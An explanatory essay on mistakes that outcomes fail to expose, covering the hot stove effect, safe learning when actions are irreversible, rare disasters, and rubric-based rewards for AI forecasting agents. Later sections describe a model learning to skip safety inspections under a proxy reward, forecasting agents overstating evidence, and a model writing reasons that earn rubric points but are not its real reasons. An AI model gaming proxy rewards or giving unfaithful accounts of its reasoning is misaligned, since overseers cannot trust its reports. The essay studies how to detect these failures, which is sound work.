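Some mistakes never produce a result that exposes them. A firm that drops a good supplier after one late delivery stops learning about that supplier. A dangerous policy can go for years without an accident, and an adviser may have made the right choice every time so far for poor reasons. More data would correct some of these errors but not others.

### Dropping an option too soon

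Suppose many firms know from long experience that supplier B delivers 70% of orders on time. Each firm then tries supplier A, and returns to B for good if A's on-time record ever falls below 70%. A's true rate is 80%, so every firm should stay with A. But if any of A's first three deliveries is late, A's record falls to 67% or less, and the firm drops it. This happens to 49% of the firms, and by the tenth order 56% have gone back to B.

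Later outcomes don't reveal these firms' mistake. B still delivers 70% of orders on time, as they expected, and they don't know that A would have made one fewer late delivery in every ten orders. They would correct the opposite error. If A's true rate were 60% but its first deliveries were on time, the firms would keep using A until its record fell below 70%.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterward wouldn't sit even on a cold one. They show that learners who repeat whatever has succeeded are biased against options that look worse at first than they are, especially risky and novel ones.

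After ten orders, the firms' recorded on-time rates for A average only 60%. But about 80% of all their deliveries from A combined were on time, because the firms that stayed with A contribute most of those deliveries. The firms that dropped A each have only a few unlucky deliveries from it. Sharing records or trying A again would correct their error, but ordering more from B would not, because those orders add no information about A.

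The same bias appears when a learner samples an option less often instead of dropping it. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) describes a learner who draws two results from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more results, and otherwise only one more. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of such learners end up with a negative average. Ten more results bring a first average of +1 down to an expected +0.17 or so, whereas one more result brings a first average of −1 up only to an expected −0.67. The bias grows in proportion to the standard deviation, which helps to explain why it affects risky options more.

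Shrinking early results towards a prior estimate helps. A firm that starts with an estimated on-time rate of 0.75, weighted as if it came from 20 deliveries, would keep A after one late delivery (0.71) but drop it after two in a row (0.68). Denrell proves that learners who apply Bayes' rule with a correct prior form estimates that are unbiased on average. But in the standard case, where results and prior are both normally distributed, most of these learners end up with an estimate below the prior mean if they sample more after a good start.

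The firms could also commit to ten orders with A before judging it, and only 12% would then drop it. But if A's true rate were 50%, those ten orders would bring two more late deliveries than ten with B, compared with about half an extra late delivery under the original rule. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off, in which slower or less precise learning gives good options time to recover from a bad start but also makes people persist with poor ones.

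*The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, by Rich and Gureckis, shows that people can fall into a similar trap by noticing too little about each case. Suppose supplier A is slow only in December, and a buyer's first two orders with A happen to fall in that month. If the buyer notices the supplier but not the month, they will avoid A all year and never discover that it is reliable from January to November.

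### When a trial could be ruinous

A firm can safely place ten trial orders if the worst result is a late delivery, but perhaps not if it is buying brake parts. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) write in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that most learning methods with mathematical guarantees rely on trying everything. These guarantees limit how far the learner's total reward can fall below that of a reference policy. They usually assume that the learner can recover from any error, for example because someone periodically returns it to the start.

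A problem that Plaut and colleagues call "Heaven or Hell" shows why some such assumption is necessary. A learner has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing distinguishes them in advance, so the learner can only guess, and no method can guarantee a good result. Some researchers avoid the problem by comparing the learner only with the best it could do from its present position. By that standard, a learner stuck with low reward is doing perfectly well, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

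Refusing to act is safe, but the learner finds out nothing about the action it refused. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that sees a new situation in each round. It can abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to its usual policy, for a reward of at most 1 or a loss of any size. Liaw and Plaut prove that a learner that always commits in the first round can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. They also prove that if every situation is very unfamiliar, no method, however cautious, can guarantee good results.

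Between these extremes, a cautious learner can succeed if rewards change gradually from one situation to the next. Suppose committing has a positive reward in a familiar situation, and the reward falls by at most 2 for each unit of distance from it. A trial at distance 1 can lose no more than 2, while a trial at distance 100 could lose 200. Liaw and Plaut have the learner commit only within a trusted distance, and only where earlier results haven't already shown that committing is harmful. The trusted distance is greater when more rounds lie ahead, because later gains can then make up for a larger mistake, but a one-shot decision has no later rounds.

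### Asking someone who knows

A learner can find out that an action is dangerous without trying it if it can ask a *mentor*, such as a doctor who supervises an AI surgeon. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) aims to keep the total chance of catastrophe low over a long series of decisions. This is hard because a learner that is 99.9% safe on each decision has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without a catastrophe.

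Their first result is that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any learner must either ask for help constantly or, in the worst case, be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor follows one of a known set of rules, and this set is simple enough to learn from examples in ordinary conditions, the learner can become almost as safe as the mentor while asking about a shrinking share of its decisions.

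The learner decides when to ask by comparing situations. If the present one is close enough to an earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it is considering, it goes ahead. Otherwise it asks. This depends on an assumption called *local generalization*, which limits how much safety the learner can lose by reusing advice from a similar situation:

|safety of the mentor's action here − safety here of the mentor's action there| ≤ L × distance between here and there,

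where L is a constant. The assumption fails if a small change in the description of a situation can turn a safe action into a fatal one.

In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that the same approach also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor would when actions are irreversible and there are no resets. They say the method is not ready for practical use, because it must measure perfectly how far each situation is from earlier ones, and nobody knows how to build a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. It can also need to ask for help very often. Ignoring constant factors, their upper bound for a million decisions is about 32,000 questions if one number describes each situation, and about 530,000 if ten numbers do.

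For a single decision, the method's learner has no earlier advice to compare, so it always asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do. It can therefore repeat the mentor's mistakes. A firm buying brake parts can find an engineer who has inspected thousands of them, but a board considering a merger unlike any other may find nobody with comparable experience.

### Robots with only one attempt

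In *You Only Live Once*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced *single-life reinforcement learning*, in which a robot must complete a task once, without help or resets, in conditions that differ from its earlier experience. For example, a rescue robot that knows a building might have to fetch something from it after a disaster. Their method rewards the robot for returning to the kinds of states that looked most promising in its earlier data, to help it recover when it gets stuck. In four simulated settings, this was 20% to 60% more successful than the alternatives. However, they assume that the robot can recover from any mistake, so a Heaven or Hell choice can never arise.

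Later methods rely more on skills the robot already has. In *Adapt On-the-Go* (Chen, Chada and colleagues, 2023), a four-legged robot chooses among previously learned behaviours by estimating how well each would work at that moment. It adapted more than twice as efficiently as existing methods, and moved forward with roller skates on its feet. *Commonsense Reasoning for Legged Robot Adaptation with Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses a model that interprets images and text to choose the skill. The robot had to reach a red chew toy across varied terrain, using only its camera. This method was the only one to succeed in most trials in all five settings, but each method had only five trials per setting.

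Resets also help a robot by returning it to places it might not reach alone. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) reports that without resets, robots can explore poorly and learn much more slowly, or not at all. Making the robot's choices more random whenever its performance stalled or declined was an effective remedy. As with dropped suppliers, the solution is to try more things, which is acceptable only if the robot can't destroy itself.

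Software agents now often work without resets too. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work through up to 40 tasks in one continuous session. Two of three leading models did about as well as when they started each task afresh, but DeepSeek v4 Pro's success rate fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points. The researchers then trained another model inside long sessions. On coding tasks unlike those in its training, its success rate was 6.0 points lower in continuous sessions than with fresh starts. The gap was 21.9 points for a version trained on separate tasks. The training still relied on replay, since the model continued each saved session eight times.

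### Disasters that haven't happened yet

If a firm makes 100 independent decisions without a disaster, the disaster rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of 100 decisions without a disaster is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. For n decisions without a disaster, the upper limit is about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 decisions without a disaster, and 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

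Suppose two advisers each buy brake parts from supplier A. One has every batch inspected and the other doesn't. A defective batch on the road would cost the firm £10 million.

| | Inspects | Doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Orders on time | 80% | 80% |
| Profit on an ordinary order | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Chance of a disaster per order | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected disaster loss per order | £100 | £10,000 |
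| Chance of no disaster in 100 orders | 99.9% | 90.5% |

The second adviser loses the firm an average of £9,000 per order, but the two will probably have identical records after 100 orders. If neither has had a disaster by then, the evidence favours the careful adviser by only 1.1 to 1. It would take about 3,000 orders without a disaster to raise that to 20 to 1.

If inspection costs £100 an order, the careful adviser makes £900 on an ordinary order, and the careless one misleadingly looks better in the records until a disaster happens. Suppose a company employs 500 advisers of each kind and ranks them by profit after 100 orders each. About 452 of the careless advisers will have had no disaster, and they will fill the top places.

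Training a model on these profits could have the same effect. If half the orders in a batch of 100 are inspected, there is a 95% chance of no disaster, in which case skipping inspection looks £100 better. A disaster in the other 5% of batches should outweigh these apparent savings because it costs so much. But if the training method limits how far any one batch can move the model, to keep training stable, a disaster may count for little more than an ordinary batch, and the model would then learn to skip inspections.

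More data would eventually reveal the difference, since both disaster rates are identified, but the firm would have to suffer the disasters to count them. Plaut and colleagues (2024) make a related point. Their learner never observes its rewards, because those rewards are chances of avoiding catastrophe, and in the real world people can observe only whether a catastrophe occurred.

*Experiencing the Improbable* distinguishes between treating a rare event in an organisation as a probability to estimate from its frequency and treating it as an occasion to make sense of its particular features. When disasters are too rare for a firm to measure their frequency, it can study the steps that would lead to one, which, like near misses, are more common. Suppose one batch in 50 is defective and the firm's final test misses one defective batch in 20. If the test is no more likely to miss the defects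 that cause accidents than other defects, the disaster rate without inspection is 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 1,000. Testing 1,000 ordinary batches would give the firm about 20 defects to count, and testing 400 deliberately defective ones would give it about 20 misses. Seeing 20 disasters would take 20,000 orders and cost £200 million.

This works only for causes the firm has thought of, and only if those causes are independent or the firm has measured how they are connected. If the same damp warehouse corrodes the parts and disrupts the testing equipment, multiplying the two rates will understate the danger.

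### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Suppose one adviser chooses supplier A because of its delivery record, and another chooses A because it comes first in the alphabet. While A remains the better supplier, their choices and results are the same. Then A's drivers announce a strike, which lowers its chance of delivering on time to 0.2. The first adviser switches to B, whose chance is still 0.7, and the second stays with A. Even a million earlier orders would not have revealed this difference, because both advisers would have chosen A every time.

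In Froger and colleagues' continuous sessions, an agent wrote a program that fetched a user's contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The program worked for anyone with 130 contacts or fewer. It stayed in the agent's files, so the agent reused it in later tasks, along with its hidden limit. Tasks that used programs with such limits still succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% when the program checked that it had fetched every record. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the flaw usually didn't show in the result.

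Bad reasoning can also go unnoticed when forecasts are judged only by their outcomes. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 150 attempts by leading AI agents to answer 30 live Polymarket questions. Some agents overstated their evidence, some treated the forecast as something to look up, and some reasoned illogically. Agents picked the correct outcome about as often when they made these errors as when they didn't.

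This is good evidence that you can tell little about an agent's reasoning from a correct answer, but it doesn't prove that the errors were harmless. With only 30 events, a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed. The comparison also counted only whether the forecast favoured the right side, so it did not penalise an agent for saying 95% when it should have said 65%.

A bad choice can also go unnoticed when the log omits what the adviser knew. Suppose the adviser chose A just before the strike and the goods happened to arrive on time. The choice was better than B by 0.1 if nobody outside A knew about the strike, but worse by 0.5 if the strike notice was on the adviser's desk. The log entry is "A, on time" in both cases, and only a copy of what was on the desk that morning would distinguish them.

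### Judging the reasons beforehand

A firm can judge a decision before the result arrives if the adviser writes down the reasons. A useful record would list the options considered, the probability of success for each, the evidence and its date, and what each result would be worth. A reviewer could then check whether the adviser had looked for news of strikes, whether the probabilities fitted the evidence, and whether the choice followed from them. The reviewer should not know how the order turned out, to avoid judging the reasons by the result.

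Chai and colleagues turned this kind of review into a reward for training an AI forecaster. The agent periodically pauses its research to write notes on its current probabilities, evidence, search history and what it still needs to find out. It then discards the raw search results and continues from the notes. The notes save space and record what the agent knew at each stage.

Another model, GLM-5.2, scores each stage with a *rubric*, a fixed list of criteria, without seeing the event's outcome. The rubric has three criteria each for the search, the evidence, the inferences, the probabilities and the notes, and each criterion is worth 0, 1 or 2 points. The reward is the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent commits a serious fault, such as inventing a fact, the reward is −1 regardless of its other scores. The agent gets these rewards immediately, while the outcome may not be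 known for months.

The researchers first trained Qwen3.6, a 35-billion-parameter model, to imitate good examples of research with notes. They chose these examples without regard to whether the forecasts were correct. They then trained the model on rubric rewards for 680 questions, using either GRPO or PPO, an older method that learns a baseline with a value model. The table gives Brier scores on 229 questions from ForecastBench and 126 from a Polymarket test they built. Lower scores are better.

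| Forecaster | ForecastBench | Polymarket test |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| With notes, no training | not tested | 0.193 |
| After imitation training | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| After rubric training with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| After rubric training with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.199 | 0.153 |
| Market price | not reported | 0.134 |

The PPO-trained version had the best scores of any AI agent in the comparison, including some far larger ones. It also did better than its judge, GLM-5.2, which scored 0.174 on the Polymarket test without the notes, so a model can apparently recognise good research without being the best forecaster.

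The rubric's contribution is clearer on ForecastBench, where PPO training lowered the score from 0.192 to 0.151. On the Polymarket test, most of the improvement came from the notes and the imitation training. With only 126 questions, the further drop from 0.162 to 0.147 could be luck, and the model picked the right side on one question fewer than before. The researchers also stress that all 26 of its forecasts with more than 90% confidence were correct, which is encouraging but still compatible with an error rate of up to about 11%.

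The same rubric did not always help. When the researchers trained the original model without notes and gave one reward for the whole attempt, PPO worsened its score on the Polymarket test from 0.221 to about 0.238, while GRPO improved it to about 0.162. The rubric seems to work better when applied to short stages of research, although the versions with notes also had imitation training. The main comparison doesn't include a version trained on outcomes, so it doesn't show whether rubric rewards are better than Brier rewards for the same model.

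### Checking the rubric

A rubric score is a *proxy reward*, a measurable signal that stands in for the quality someone wants. Chai and colleagues show mathematically that if a stage's score equalled the change it made to the expected final reward, training on the scores would move the model in the same direction on average as training on outcomes, with less noise from later events. For example, a stage of research that raised the expected reward from 0.60 to 0.65 should score 0.05.

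Their actual rubric awards points for good practice, but nothing ensures that those points match changes in expected reward. They prove that an imperfect rubric still improves on outcomes if its errors are small enough. Suppose the updates have a standard deviation of 0.40 when they use outcomes and 0.25 when they use an ideal rubric. For the guarantee to hold, the rubric's typical added error must be below 0.15. Measuring that error requires knowing the expected reward before and after each stage, but a one-shot decision lacks that baseline.

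Reviewers can apply some criteria without first checking them against outcomes. An invented source is a fault whatever happens next, and so is a set of probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes that adds up to 120%. A reviewer can also test whether an adviser's choice follows from the adviser's own figures. But reviewers need evidence from outcomes to judge whether four sources are better than two, or how far a rumour of a strike should move a forecast. Reviewers who have never compared such rules with outcomes may just be rewarding reports that look thorough.

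Checking a rubric's criteria against results takes many decisions. If choices that score well on the rubric succeed 80% of the time and choices that score badly succeed 70% of the time, a firm needs about 290 of each to detect the difference, as it did with suppliers A and B, and it must have recorded the reasons for every choice. To test a criterion meant to prevent disasters that happen once in 1,000 orders, the firm would need thousands of orders. The finding that faulty forecasts were right about as often as sound ones shows how easily such a comparison can fail to support even a sensible rubric.

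Training may also teach the model to write whatever reasons earn points, even if they aren't the real reasons for its choice. The adviser who chooses suppliers alphabetically could easily produce a good report about A's delivery record. If the adviser is an AI model, the firm can test whether the stated reasons are real by giving it the same file with a strike notice added, or with the suppliers' names swapped, and seeing whether its choice changes. The firm places the order only once, but it can run the model on the decision as often as it likes. These tests show which facts influence the choice, but not how much influence each fact should have.

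Brier scores are calculated from outcomes, so the lower scores after training support this rubric for the kind of question tested. The Polymarket questions in the test resolved within a day or so, and hundreds of similar ones appear every month. A board that used the same rubric to review the case for a merger would probably catch invented facts and careless arithmetic. Testing whether a high score also makes a merger more likely to succeed would take hundreds of mergers, with the boards' reasons recorded before each vote.
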